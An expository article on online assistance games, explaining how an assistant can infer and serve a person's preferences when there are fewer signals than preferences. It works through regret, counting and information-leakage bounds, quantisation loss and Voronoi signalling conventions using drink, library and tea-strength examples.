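# Learning preferences from human feedback when there are fewer signals than preferences

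## A person with a preference and an assistant that sees only a signal

An assistance game is a mathematical model of helping someone whose wishes the helper does not know. Its two players, a person and an assistant, earn the same reward, which depends on what the person wants. Only the person knows what that is, so the assistant has to infer it from what it sees the person do. AI researchers use these games to study how a machine could serve people when nobody can write down its goal in advance. Helping is harder when the person has more possible wishes than distinguishable ways of expressing them.

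A person at a desk wants tea, coffee or water and has two unlabelled buttons, left and right. An assistant in the kitchen sees which button the person pressed and brings a drink. Both get a reward of 1 if it is the drink the person wanted, and 0 if it isn't. Next time, the person may want something else.

### One round of the game

Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, define an online assistance game, which is this situation repeated over many rounds with the numbers left open. In each round the person has one of N possible preferences (here N = 3) and sends one of M signals (here M = 2). A signal is any action that the assistant can tell apart from the person's other actions. The assistant chooses among its own responses, here the three drinks. A reward function assigns a number between 0 and 1 to every combination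 of signal, response and preference. A round then goes like this:

1. The person observes the current preference and sends a signal.
2. The assistant sees the signal, but not the preference, and responds.
3. Both receive the same reward.

The reward depends partly on the signal because an action can itself do good or harm. If the right button were at the far end of a corridor, pressing it might lower the reward by 0.2 whichever drink arrived, and the person would have to weigh being understood against the walk. The plain version of the example is an identification game, meaning that the reward depends only on whether the assistant identifies the right preference, and not on which button the person presses.

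The person learns much more from a round than the assistant does. If the person wants tea, presses left and gets coffee, they can work out the reward for every alternative, because they know their own preference. Tea would have earned 1 and water 0, whichever button they had pressed. In online learning, the study of repeated decisions that improve along the way, this is called full-information feedback. The assistant sees only the left button, its own choice of coffee and a reward of 0, so it cannot tell whether tea or water would have earned the 1. This is called bandit feedback, because a gambler who plays one slot machine, or "one-armed bandit", learns only what that machine pays.

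The preference can also change from round to round, so a press in round 10 may give no information about what the person wants in round 11. If the person wanted the same drink all week, each press could add to what the assistant knows about that drink. With changing preferences, the assistant can reliably carry forward only a sense of what the buttons mean.

### Policies and regret

A human policy is a rule from preferences to signals, such as signaling left for tea and right for coffee or water. An assistant policy is a rule from signals to responses, such as bringing tea for left and coffee for right. Together they make a joint policy. In the drinks example there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 human policies and 3 × 3 = 9 assistant policies, so there are 72 joint policies, few enough to check by hand. With 30 preferences, 10 signals and 30 responses, there are about 6 × 10^44, too many to find the best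 one by checking each.

The players' policies change as they learn. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues measure the pair's performance by assistance regret, which is the total that the best single joint policy in hindsight would have earned over the whole sequence of preferences, minus the total the pair earned. This benchmark policy is used in every round and is limited to the same M signals as the pair.

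In a four-round example, the person wants tea, then coffee, then tea, then water. Under the best fixed joint policy, the person sends left for tea and right for coffee or water, and the assistant responds to left with tea and to right with coffee.

| Round | Preference | Button | Drink brought | Reward earned | Reward under the best fixed joint policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | tea | left | coffee | 0 | 1 |
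| 2 | coffee | right | coffee | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | tea | left | tea | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | water | right | coffee | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | | | 2 | 3 |

With two buttons, a fixed assistant policy can bring at most two different drinks. The best choice is tea (wanted twice) plus either of the others (wanted once each), so no fixed joint policy does better than 3. The regret is therefore 3 − 2 = 1.

The pair got two drinks wrong, but the regret is only 1. Round 1 failed only because the person and the assistant had no convention yet. Round 4 failed because the right button already meant coffee and the left meant tea, and the benchmark fails there too. So a regret of zero would mean that the pair did as well as any fixed use of two buttons could have, even if the person sometimes got the wrong drink.

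Most of the results in the 2026 paper concern a more lenient measure, approximate regret, which replaces the benchmark's total with a fraction α of it:

approximate regret = α × (total for the best fixed joint policy) − (total the pair earned)

The usual fraction is α = 1 − 1/e, or about 63%. In the four rounds above, 63% of 3 is about 1.90 and the pair earned 2, so the approximate regret is about −0.10. It is negative because the pair beat the reduced target. The reduction is considerable, though. If the person wants each drink in a third of the rounds, the best fixed joint policy earns 0.67 a round on average and the reduced target is 0.42, while an assistant that ignored the buttons and always brought tea would earn 0.33. The target is reduced because, under a standard assumption of complexity theory, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction in every game.

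How regret grows with the number of rounds, T, determines whether the pair closes the gap to the benchmark over a long run. Regret is sublinear if its average per round shrinks towards zero. If regret equals the square root of T, for example, it is 10 after 100 rounds and 100 after 10,000, so the average falls from 0.1 a round to 0.01. Linear regret grows in proportion to T, so a pair that loses an average of 0.1 a round to the benchmark over 100 rounds still loses an average of 0.1 a round over 10,000.

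The meaning of regret also depends on how the preferences are chosen. A fixed-in-advance sequence ("oblivious" in the literature) may look irregular, but nothing the players do can change it, so they could have earned the benchmark's total. A reactive adversary ("adaptive" in the literature) picks each preference after seeing the history of play. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012) point out in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* that regret then loses much of its plain meaning, because a pair that had played differently would have faced different preferences.

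### Naming a preference, serving it, and learning to serve it

In the drinks example, bringing the right drink is equivalent to knowing what the person wants. This equivalence is special to identification games, and it makes it easy to confuse goals that are separate in general.

The most demanding goal is exact recovery, which means that the assistant can always identify from the signal which of the N preferences the person holds. With three drinks and two buttons, the assistant cannot do this in a single round, because two of the drinks must share a button.

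Choosing the best response can take much less information than identifying the exact preference. If the assistant only puts the kettle on or fills a glass from the tap, and the person makes the hot drink, "left" can stand for tea or coffee and "right" for water. The assistant never learns which hot drink the person wants, but it earns the full reward every time.

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which introduced the term, has an example with the same property. A person and a robot make paperclips and staples. The person's preference is a number θ between 0 and 1, where a paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The person goes first and makes two items, which allows three signals: two staples, one of each, or two paperclips. Three signals cannot identify one number among infinitely many. Suppose the person makes two staples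 exactly when θ is below one third. A robot that sees two staples can then infer only that θ is in that range. It can make 90 staples, 90 paperclips or 50 of each. For every θ in the range, the staples are worth 90 × (1 − θ), which is more than 60, while the mixed batch is worth 50 and the paperclips are worth less than 30. The robot should therefore make staples, and it doesn't need to know the exact value of θ.

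Larger tasks have room for this as well. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, trained an assistant to help build houses in a Minecraft-like world with about 10^400 possible target structures. A player there has a little over 20,000 possible actions, many of them invalid at any given moment, so a single action says very little about which house the player has in mind. Some kinds of help need very little information anyway, and the researchers give digging a foundation as an example. Placing the final decorations needs a lot. In tests with a simulated human builder, the assistant built about 27% of the target structure, and the builder's own count of blocks placed and broken fell from about 200 to 158. (The target house stays the same throughout an episode, so this assistant could also build up evidence over many actions, which the online game does not promise.)

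An assistant can also fail in the opposite way, by knowing exactly what the person wants but being unable to provide it. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) explicitly distinguishes between working out someone's rewards from their behaviour and using the result to help them, and notes that solving the first problem is of no use if the assistant can't solve the second.

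Learning over time adds a difficulty even when there are plenty of signals. In the kettle example, two buttons are enough for perfect service, but the person and the assistant still have to agree on which button means the kettle. Suppose the person wants a hot drink and presses left, and the assistant fills a glass. Both conclude that they had the convention backwards. The person switches to the right button for hot drinks, while the assistant decides that left means kettle and right means tap. The next request for tea fails in the same way. Each correction is sensible, but they cancel out because both players make them at the same time. This could continue indefinitely, with regret growing in every round, even though a perfect joint policy exists and is easy to describe.

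Assistance regret directly measures success only at the last of these goals, learning to do as well as the best fixed joint policy. A pair that always serves tea and coffee correctly but never serves water correctly can have zero regret. Low regret therefore doesn't show that the assistant understands what the person wants. Nor can we tell how much reward is at stake from a proof of impossible exact recovery by itself.

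### Where the model comes from

Laidlaw and colleagues trace assistance games, which existed before the name, to 2014 work by Fern and colleagues on "hidden-goal Markov decision processes" and to the 2016 paper on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. Fern and colleagues treated the person as part of the environment, which the assistant observes and predicts. In the 2016 paper, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues made the person a player. Both players receive the person's reward, but only the person knows the reward function, so the person has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn without adding either as a separate objective. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour, leaves out these incentives because it assumes that the person does the task as well as possible, regardless of who is watching.

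In the 2016 game, unlike the online one, chance picks the preference at the start from a distribution that both players know, and the preference then stays fixed. The paper also defines "regret" differently, as the shortfall against a robot that knows the true preference. By that definition, regret over the four rounds in the table would be 4 − 2 = 2 instead of 1, because a fully informed assistant would have brought the water.

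The best policy pair in the 2016 paper is the one the person and the assistant could reach if they coordinated perfectly before the person learned the preference. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can program a person to follow such a plan, and they leave how two independent players arrive at matching policies to future research. This is the kettle problem, and Ananthakrishnan and colleagues start from it. Their players don't agree on a plan beforehand, and the preference may change every round. Their main results are bounds on how fast approximate regret can grow when the sequence of preferences is fixed in advance.

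They describe their algorithms as the first provably efficient ones for repeated assistance games. That seems fair for this model, but Chan and colleagues had already proved regret results about repeated assistance in 2019, for a person who is still finding out what they like. In each round of their game, the person suggests an option, the robot decides which option to take, and only the person sees the reward. Chan and colleagues also treat the easier case of a person who already knows which option is best and suggests it more often than any other. A robot that always takes the most frequently suggested option then has a total expected regret that stays finite however long the game goes on. But the rewards in that game never change, and the person can suggest any option, so there are as many signals as options, whereas the person with two buttons and three drinks has fewer.

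## Why exact recovery needs as many signals as preferences

If tea and coffee share the left button, the assistant sees the same press in both cases. Any rule for reading the buttons therefore gives the same answer for both, and that answer is wrong in at least one case. More computing power wouldn't help the assistant tell the two cases apart.

In a single round without noise, exact recovery is possible if and only if there are at least as many signals as preferences. A human policy assigns one of M signals to each of N preferences. If M is smaller than N, at least two preferences share a signal, by the pigeonhole principle. An assistant policy maps each signal to one guess, so it can guess at most M different preferences and is wrong whenever the person holds any other. With 1,000 preferences and 8 signals, it is wrong about at least 992 of them. If M is at least N, each preference can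 have its own signal, and an assistant that knows which signal stands for which preference makes no mistakes.

This argument applies when a person sends one signal about one preference. If the preference lasts, the person can send several signals and combine them into a longer code. Confusing two preferences also does no harm if the same response satisfies both, as with the kettle.

### Randomising

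The players might try to get around the shortage by varying what they do. The person could toss a coin between the buttons when they want coffee, and the assistant could answer a left press with tea 70% of the time and coffee 30% of the time. Write h(a|θ) for the probability that a person with preference θ sends signal a, and g(θ|a) for the probability that the assistant names θ after seeing a. If the two randomise independently, the chance that the assistant gets θ right is the sum of h(a|θ) × g(θ|a) over all signals. Each h is at most 1, so adding up these chances over all N preferences gives

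Σ_θ Σ_a h(a|θ) g(θ|a) ≤ Σ_a Σ_θ g(θ|a) = M

The last step holds because the assistant's probabilities add up to 1 after each signal. The N chances of success therefore total at most M, and they can't all be 1 if M is below N.

The same limit applies if the players share a source of randomness. Suppose they both see a die roll and use it to choose which of the three drinks has no button this time. They then serve each drink correctly two thirds of the time it is wanted, whereas with a fixed policy they would always get two drinks right and never the third. Using the die may be fairer, but the three success rates still add up to 2.

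Randomising doesn't raise the average success rate either when the preference comes from a known distribution. A randomised pair's success rate is a weighted average of the success rates of the fixed joint policies it mixes, so it can't exceed the best of them. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues use part of this reasoning in their proof that assistance games are computationally hard. They show that even if the human policy is random, the assistant can respond optimally without randomising, by picking the response with the highest expected reward after each signal.

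### The best success rate with M signals

The assistant's lowest possible failure rate depends on how common each preference is. A preference's prior probability, or prior, is its probability before any signal arrives. An assistant that names at most M preferences can be right only when the person holds one of them, so its success rate is at most the sum of their priors. The person and the assistant can reach this limit by giving each of those preferences its own signal. The best possible success rate in a noise-free identification game is therefore the sum of the M largest priors.

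If the priors are 0.5 for tea, 0.3 for coffee and 0.2 for water, the best success rate with two buttons is 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8, achieved by leaving out water. Leaving out coffee instead would give 0.7, and leaving out tea would give 0.5, which the assistant could match without any buttons by always bringing tea. With equal priors, the best rate is M/N, or two thirds for the drinks.

With 1,000 preferences and only 8 signals, exact recovery is impossible, but the best success rate depends on how likely each preference is. The rate is 0.008 if all the preferences are equally likely, and at least 0.95 if 8 of them account for 95% of what the person wants.

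*Nash Codes for Noisy Channels* (Hernández and von Stengel, 2014) contains the assistant's side of this result. It studies a sender and a receiver who both gain only if the receiver correctly identifies the sender's situation. When several situations share a symbol, the receiver does best to name the one with the highest weight, which is its prior times the receiver's payoff for getting it right. In an identification game every payoff is 1, so only the priors matter. But suppose the person needs the water to take medicine, and getting it right is worth three times as much as getting tea or coffee right. The weights become 0.5 for tea, 0.3 for coffee and 0.6 for water, so the pair should now give up on coffee.

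The person and the assistant can each respond as well as possible to the other and still fall short of the best success rate. With the original priors, suppose the person presses left for tea or coffee and right for water, and the assistant answers left with tea and right with water. They succeed 70% of the time. The person can't get coffee from either button, and the assistant can't do better than tea on the left and water on the right. Neither gains by changing alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium. To reach 80%, the person has to start pressing right for coffee, and the assistant has to start answering right with coffee. Hernández and von Stengel prove that a code that is best for the receiver is always an equilibrium, but this example shows that the converse is false.

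In the online game, the frequencies of the preferences over the whole sequence replace the priors. The benchmark is the best fixed joint policy, which in an identification game identifies the M most frequent preferences. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues analyze the case of N − 1 signals, where the rarest preference occurs in at most 1/N of the rounds, so the benchmark earns at least (N − 1)/N per round. The same reasoning gives at least M/N for any smaller number of signals M.

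### Signals that the assistant sometimes misreads

So far the assistant has always known which button the person pressed. Now let W(y|a) be the probability that the assistant receives y when the person sends a. After receiving y, the assistant names one preference, and the person sends some signal a for that preference. With equal priors, that case adds (1/N) × W(y|a) to the success rate. The most it could add is the value for the signal likeliest to produce y, so

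success rate ≤ (1/N) × Σ_y max_a W(y|a)

The person and the assistant can reach this limit if there are at least as many preferences as signals. The person uses every signal for at least one preference, and the assistant names a preference whose signal was the most likely source of what it received.

The sum replaces M in M/N, so it acts as an effective number of signals. Suppose the assistant misreads each button as the other 10% of the time. The largest probability of receiving "left" is then 0.9, and the same is true of "right", so the two buttons count as 1.8 signals. With three equally likely drinks, the success rate is at most 1.8/3 = 0.6, compared with 0.67 without errors. If the assistant misreads each button half the time, the sum is 1, and the buttons carry no more information than a single signal would, which is none.

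A missing press does less damage than a misread one. If 10% of presses never reach the assistant, and it knows when one is missing, the effective number is 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.1 = 1.9. The assistant has to guess in those rounds, but some of its guesses are right.

This quantity comes from computer security, where it measures how much an observation helps an attacker guess a secret, and where the aim is to keep it small rather than large. In *Quantitative notions of leakage for one-try attacks*, Braun, Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi studied an attacker who gets only one guess, as the assistant does in a single round. They took the factor by which an observation improves the attacker's chance of guessing right and maximised it over all priors. The maximum is the sum above, and it is reached when all secrets are equally likely. Its logarithm has several names, including min-entropy capacity and,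 in *An Extension of the Adversarial Threat Model in Quantitative Information Flow* (2024), Bayes capacity.

Issa, Wagner and Kamath (2018) use a third name, maximal leakage, in *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage*. They prove that whatever the attacker wants to guess about the secret, and whatever the priors, the observation multiplies the chance of success by at most this number. In the drinks example with priors of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, an assistant without buttons succeeds with probability 0.5, the largest prior, so the misread buttons allow at most 1.8 × 0.5 = 0.9. The limit isn't tight for unequal priors, though. The best the pair can do is use the buttons for tea and coffee, which succeeds in 0.9 × (0.5 + 0.3) = 0.72 of rounds.

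### Why bits can mislead about a single guess

With three equally likely drinks, two buttons that the assistant misreads 10% of the time can reach a success rate of 0.6. Channel capacity, the more familiar measure of a noisy signal, would give too low a limit. It is the largest number of bits the signal can reliably carry per use, which is about 0.53 for these buttons. Since b bits can distinguish 2^b possibilities, using capacity would make the buttons worth 2^0.53, or about 1.44 signals, and limit the success rate to 0.48.

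Capacity measures how much information the receiver can recover almost without error, typically by using the channel many times, whereas maximal leakage measures how much the signals can improve the odds of a single guess. An assistant with one guess benefits from better odds even if the guess is still unreliable. Issa and colleagues show that maximal leakage is never smaller than capacity when the person can use every signal, and that it can exceed capacity by any factor. If the assistant misreads 45% of presses, the capacity is only about 0.007 bits, but the buttons still count as 1.1 signals and raise the chance of a correct guess by a tenth.

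Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, converts bits into a minimum error rate. It uses the mutual information I between the preference and what the assistant receives, which is the average number of bits by which the signal reduces uncertainty about the preference. For N equally likely preferences,

error rate ≥ 1 − (I + 1) / log₂ N

Fano's inequality can be very loose. One of eight noise-free signals carries at most 3 bits. With 1,000 preferences, log₂ N is about 9.97, so the inequality gives an error rate of at least 1 − 4/9.97, or about 0.60. The counting argument shows that the true minimum is 0.992. For three drinks and two buttons, Fano's bound is negative, so it rules out nothing.

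The minimum from Fano's inequality is loose because the same number of bits can help a guesser a lot or hardly at all. Suppose a faulty intercom replaced the 8 signals, transmitting the exact preference 30% of the time and otherwise nothing. It would also carry about 3 bits on average, but the assistant would now be right about 30% of the time. Fano's inequality uses only the number of bits, so its minimum must be low enough to hold for the intercom too. Issa and colleagues give a more extreme example from the security literature, in which an attacker tries to guess an 80-bit secret. One observation reveals the first 11 bits and leaves the attacker with a 2^−69 chance of guessing the rest. Another reveals slightly less information on average, about 10.2 bits, but lets the attacker guess the whole secret at least one time in eight.

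Fano's inequality is more useful when the aim is a low error rate and a rough answer in bits is enough. It shows that identifying one of 1,000 equally likely preferences 90% of the time requires at least about 8.0 bits. The exact requirement without noise is 900 different signals, or about 9.8 bits. The inequality also works when someone can put an upper limit on the information in a signal but doesn't know the details of the noise.

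*The Alignment Bottleneck* (Cao, 2025) applies the inequality in this way to human feedback on language models. It describes feedback as two stages, in which a person first compresses what they want into a judgment and then expresses the judgment as a rating or a choice. Neither stage can restore information that the other loses, so the stage with less capacity limits the whole. From this the paper derives a minimum risk, and concludes that more labels can't reduce the risk below it if the capacity and the complexity of the person's values stay fixed. The conclusion depends on the assistant inferring each target from a single piece of feedback, because information from many labels about the same lasting preference can add up.

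### What counts as a signal

All these results depend on M, the number of signals. Counting signals is harder than counting buttons because two actions are different signals only if the assistant receives something different from each. Pressing the left button with a thumb or with a finger is one signal if the assistant only hears a bell ring. Adding a third button that rings the same bell as the right one leaves M at 2.

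When the assistant sometimes confuses two signals, the effective number of signals can be a fraction. Suppose the third button has its own bell, but the assistant confuses it with the right button's bell 30% of the time, whichever of the two rings. The left button counts as 1 signal and the other two as 0.7 each, for a total of 2.4. With three equally likely drinks, the success rate can rise from 0.67 to 0.8. If the assistant learned to tell the bells apart perfectly, exact recovery would become possible without the person changing their behaviour.

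Silence is a signal if the person can choose it and the assistant knows when to stop waiting. If no press by four o'clock means water, two buttons provide three signals, enough for three preferences. But if 10% of presses go missing, the assistant can't distinguish a missing press from a request for water, and the three signals count as only 0.9 + 0.9 + 1 = 2.8. Silence may also already have another meaning, such as that the person wants nothing. That is a fourth preference, so if all four are equally likely and 10% of presses still go missing, the best success rate is 2.8/4 = 0.7.

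Hesitation is harder to classify because people don't always choose it. If the person can deliberately press at once or wait ten seconds, and the assistant has a clock, each button provides two signals. Involuntary hesitation can also help. Suppose the person presses left for tea and right for coffee or water, but hesitates before 80% of requests for water and only 20% of requests for coffee. If the three preferences are equally likely beforehand, the same formula works when the probability of each observation depends directly on the preference. A left press counts as 1, a quick right press as 0.8 and a slow right press as 0.8. The total is 2.6, which divided by three preferences means the assistant can be right about 87% of the time.

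Timing can reveal this much in practice. Issa and colleagues describe an attack on Secure Shell, a program for encrypted remote login that sends each keystroke over the network as the user types it. An eavesdropper can't read the keystrokes, but the time between them depends on which keys the user presses. Earlier researchers used this timing to shrink the set of possible passwords at least 250-fold. A proof that an assistant can't recover a preference from M signals therefore applies only if M counts everything the assistant can observe, including information the person didn't mean to send, such as timing.

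The meaning of a signal sometimes depends on a question. "Yes" means one thing after "Do you want tea?" and another after "Do you want water?" In a single round, two answers still can't serve as four signals, because the assistant already knows which question it asked and the person's reply separates the preferences into only two groups. *Lower Bounds on the Bayesian Risk via Information Measures* (2023) gives the formula for this case under the name conditional maximal leakage. The formula computes the effective number of signals separately for each question and takes the largest, which is never more than 2 for yes-or-no questions.

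The choice of question still matters. If the priors are 0.5 for coffee, 0.3 for tea and 0.2 for water, asking about tea gives a success rate of 0.8, since the assistant brings tea after a yes and coffee after a no. Asking about water gives 0.7. The person can also tell from the question how the assistant will interpret the answer, so they don't have to learn a convention by trial and error.

Information from other sources changes the assistant's priors but not the number of signals. If the person almost always wants coffee in the morning, a clock helps the assistant guess, but the two buttons still separate the drinks into only two groups. Earlier signals can also set the context. In one algorithm by Ananthakrishnan and colleagues, the person sends a prearranged sequence of signals to announce a change of policy, and for the next few rounds the assistant reads each signal as part of a code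 that describes its new policy. The same button press then has a different meaning, but giving it that meaning takes several rounds, and the person still has only M signals to choose from in each round.

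## How many signals are enough to act well

A library keeps 1,000 books on four trolleys, 250 to each. A reader wants one book, and an assistant who doesn't know which one brings out a single trolley. Both get a reward of 1 if the book is on it and 0 otherwise. If the reader can press one of four buttons, one for each trolley, the assistant can bring the right trolley every time. If the assistant had to name the book after the same button press, and all the books were equally popular, it would succeed in only 0.4% of rounds.

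### Counting responses instead of preferences

If sending signals doesn't reduce the reward, the number of signals needed for full reward is the size of the smallest set of responses that contains a best response for every preference. A fixed assistant policy maps each signal to one response, so M signals can produce at most M different responses. If some set of M responses contains a best response for every preference, the players can give each response its own signal, and the person sends the signal for one that is best for their preference. If no such set exists, every joint policy, fixed or randomised, earns less than the best reward for at least one preference.

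The number of signals needed for full reward never exceeds the number of preferences or the number of responses. The assistant with only a kettle and a tap therefore needed just two signals. In an identification game the number is N, so full reward takes as many signals as exact recovery.

Overlaps between responses can further reduce the number of signals needed. Suppose a library has six titles and three trolleys. Trolley A carries titles 1, 2 and 3, trolley B carries 4, 5 and 6, and trolley C carries second copies of 2, 3, 4 and 5. Each trolley is a best response for some reader, but A and B together hold every title, so two signals are enough.

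When there are too few signals to earn full reward, the loss depends on how much reward the missing responses would have added. For example, if one of the four buttons in the large library breaks, the reader still gets the book 75% of the time.

When signals have costs, it also matters which signal goes with which response. Suppose 70% of readers want a book from one trolley and 30% want a book from another, and pressing the far button lowers the reward by 0.2. If the near button calls the popular trolley, the average reward is 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.94. If the far button calls it, the average is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.86. (These figures assume that people choose signals for what they tell the assistant, which they often don't.)

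### When a near miss still earns something

Many responses can be nearly right, unlike a trolley, which either has the book or doesn't. Suppose the person wants tea of some strength θ between 0 and 1, with every strength equally likely. The assistant brews tea of strength x, and the reward is 1 − (x − θ)², so the loss in each round is the squared error. No finite number of signals can identify θ exactly.

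Without an informative signal, the assistant should brew at 0.5, and the average loss is 1/12, about 0.083. With two buttons, the person can press left for anything weaker than 0.5 and right for anything stronger. The assistant can then brew at 0.25 for left and 0.75 for right, which reduces the average loss to 1/48, about 0.021.

The general formula comes from looking at one range of strengths that share a signal. If the range has width w, the best response is its midpoint, and the average squared distance from the midpoint is w²/12. The person's preference falls in that range with probability w. The total average loss is therefore the sum of w³/12 over all M ranges. If two neighbouring ranges have different widths, moving the boundary to make them equal lowers the sum, so the best division has M ranges of width 1/M:

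average loss = M × (1/M)³ / 12 = 1/(12M²)

| Signals | Average loss | Largest error in strength |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0833 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.0208 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.0093 | 0.167 |
| 5 | 0.0033 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 0.0008 | 0.05 |

Engineers call this a quantisation loss. It occurs whenever they store a continuous quantity, such as loudness, in a limited number of levels. Doubling the number of signals cuts the loss by three quarters. Most of the benefit comes from the second signal, which reduces the loss by 0.0625 a round, while the third reduces it by only about 0.012.

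Preferences with many independent attributes need many more signals. If tea has d attributes, each between 0 and 1, then dividing every attribute's range into k equal parts takes k^d signals and leaves a total squared error of d/(12k²). With one attribute, two signals cut the error to a quarter of its value without signals. With ten attributes, the same proportional cut takes 2^10 = 1,024 signals under this scheme. A person with a few buttons can therefore get tea of nearly the right strength, but can't get all ten attributes nearly right.

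### Dividing a space of preferences into cells

The tea example assumes that the person and the assistant have agreed on equal ranges. In *Voronoi Languages*, Jäger, Koch-Metzger and Riedel (2009) worked out which divisions the two could arrive at if each responds as well as possible to the other. In their game, a preference is a point in a space with any number of attributes. The person can send any of a finite set of signals without penalty, and the assistant answers each signal with a point. Both players lose more the further the assistant's point is from the person's preference.

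A signal's prototype is the assistant's answer to that signal. The person does best to send the signal whose prototype is nearest to what they want, which splits the space of preferences into cells, one for each signal. These cells form a Voronoi diagram, like a map that colours each house by its nearest post office. With ordinary straight-line distance, the cells are convex and have straight edges. The assistant does best to place each prototype at the point with the lowest expected loss over its cell, which under squared error is the average of the preferences in the cell. A Voronoi language is a pair of policies that meets both conditions.

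Jäger and colleagues prove that the Voronoi languages that use every signal are exactly the strict Nash equilibria of the game, meaning the policy pairs in which either player would do worse by making any change that matters while the other's policy stays the same. They also prove that the best possible division is always one of these equilibria. *Voronoi languages* (2011), the journal version of the paper, describes the same equilibria.

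With one attribute and equally likely preferences, only one division meets both requirements. For two signals, let K be the boundary between the two ranges on the line from 0 to 1. The assistant's prototypes are the midpoints K/2 and (1 + K)/2. The person switches signals halfway between the prototypes, at (1/2 + K)/2. This must equal K, so K = 1/2. Jäger and colleagues show in the same way that M signals must produce M equal ranges. Two players who respond well to each other and use every signal therefore reach the lowest possible loss, 1/(12M²).

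When some preferences are more common than others, the cells differ in size. In simulations by Jäger and colleagues, cells were small where preferences were dense and large where preferences were sparse. A person with an unusual preference therefore still gets a match, though a coarser one, whereas the best policy in an identification game ignores the rarest preferences altogether.

Randomising also increases the loss in this game, whereas in an identification game it may not. An assistant that hears "weak" and tosses a coin to choose between strengths of 0.2 and 0.3 loses, on average, 0.0025 more per round than one that always brews at 0.25. Jäger and colleagues prove that no policy pair with this kind of randomness can be the best.

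With two attributes, the shape of the cells also makes a small difference. Jäger and colleagues compared triangles, squares and hexagons on a square whose opposite edges join up, so that no cell sits at a border. For n cells, the loss is about 0.192/n with triangles, 0.167/n with squares and 0.160/n with hexagons, about 4% less than with squares. For each shape, halving the loss takes twice as many signals, compared with about 1.4 times as many for a single attribute.

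Suppose the assistant misreads each of the two tea buttons 10% of the time. The assistant should then hedge, but the person doesn't need to change anything. When the assistant reads a left press, the person wants weak tea (0.25 on average) with probability 0.9 and strong tea (0.75 on average) with probability 0.1, so the assistant should brew at 0.9 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.3. When it reads a right press, it should brew at 0.7. Hedging this way lowers the average loss from about 0.046 to 0.043. Bauch (2023), in *Underreaction and dynamic inconsistency in communication games under noise*, proves that the person should still choose the nearest prototype whenever an error replaces the signal with a random one that doesn't depend on the original, even if neither player knows the error rate. However, an assistant that guards against the worst case will typically hedge more after seeing a signal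 than it had planned to.

### Settling on a worse division

On a line, the best division is the only strict equilibrium, but this is no longer true with a second attribute. Suppose the person has two buttons and cares about strength and sweetness, both between 0 and 1, with every combination equally likely. The buttons could mean "weak" and "strong", with the assistant always adding a medium amount of sugar. Or they could mean "stronger than it is sweet" and "sweeter than it is strong", which cuts the square of preferences along its diagonal. Jäger and colleagues found that these are the only two Voronoi languages that use both signals, apart from versions that relabel the buttons or swap the attributes.

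Dividing by strength has a loss of 5/48, about 0.104, and dividing along the diagonal has a loss of 1/9, about 0.111. With no signals, the loss would be 1/6. The diagonal convention does worse than two buttons allow, but neither player can improve it alone, because the assistant already brews the average tea for each triangle, with strength and sweetness of 2/3 and 1/3 or the reverse, and the person already presses the button whose tea is closer to what they want.

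The players can improve on the diagonal if both change a little at the same time. Tilting it slightly and moving the two prototypes to match lowers the loss, and tilting it further lowers the loss more. Jäger and colleagues show that this makes the diagonal unstable when a population of players gradually shifts towards conventions that work better.

Other bad conventions are harder to leave. Suppose sweetness ranges only from 0 to 0.9 while strength still ranges from 0 to 1. With two buttons, it is better to divide the longer range, strength, which gives a loss of about 0.088. Dividing sweetness gives about 0.100, or 13% more, but no small change by both players reduces that loss. They would have to drop "sweet" and "unsweet" and start again with "weak" and "strong". Jäger and colleagues calculate that the worse convention is stable in this sense as long as the shorter range is more than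 about 82% of the longer one. Below that, a small tilt of the dividing line reduces the loss.

The same trap exists when the preferences are separate items, as with the two-button convention that was stuck at 70% instead of 80%. It can lose even more reward when there are enough signals for a perfect policy. For example, with the same three equally likely drinks but now three buttons, the person might press the first button for tea or coffee and either of the others for water. The assistant responds to the first button with tea or coffee, each half the time, and to the other two with water. They succeed in two thirds of rounds, no better than with two buttons.

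Neither player can improve the outcome alone. If the person presses the third button for coffee, they get water, whereas the first button gives them coffee half the time. If the assistant brings coffee after the third button, it brings the wrong drink, because the person uses that button only for water. Game theorists call such a convention partial pooling, because some preferences share a signal while others don't. Some sharing is unavoidable when there are too few signals, but here the players share one button even though they have another to spare. Hernández and von Stengel cite 2008 work by Christina Pawlowitsch showing that conventions with a shared signal and a mixed population of receivers can survive evolutionary pressure.

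Taking turns to improve doesn't solve this. If only one player revises at a time, every revision raises their shared reward or leaves it unchanged, so they can't keep undoing each other's corrections as the players in the kettle example did. But they stop at the first convention that neither can improve alone. Jäger and colleagues ran a version of this process as a computer program that repeatedly draws a batch of random preferences, matches each to its nearest prototype, and moves every prototype to the average of its matches. Statisticians use nearly the same procedure, k-means clustering, to sort data into groups.

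One run with three signals, on the square of equally likely preferences, started at an inefficient equilibrium. Chance variation between batches soon pushed the program off it. By step 100 the program had reached another inefficient equilibrium. It stayed there for a while, but by step 1,000 it had reached the division with the lowest loss. Chance variation can move the players off an unstable convention like the diagonal, but it is much less likely to move them off a stable one like "sweet" and "unsweet", because every small step away from a stable convention makes the outcome worse.

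### Searching for the best assistant policy

A planner who knew how often each preference comes up could try to avoid these traps by calculating the best joint policy in advance and giving it to both players. The obvious obstacle is the number of joint policies, about 6 × 10^44 for 30 preferences, 10 signals and 30 responses.

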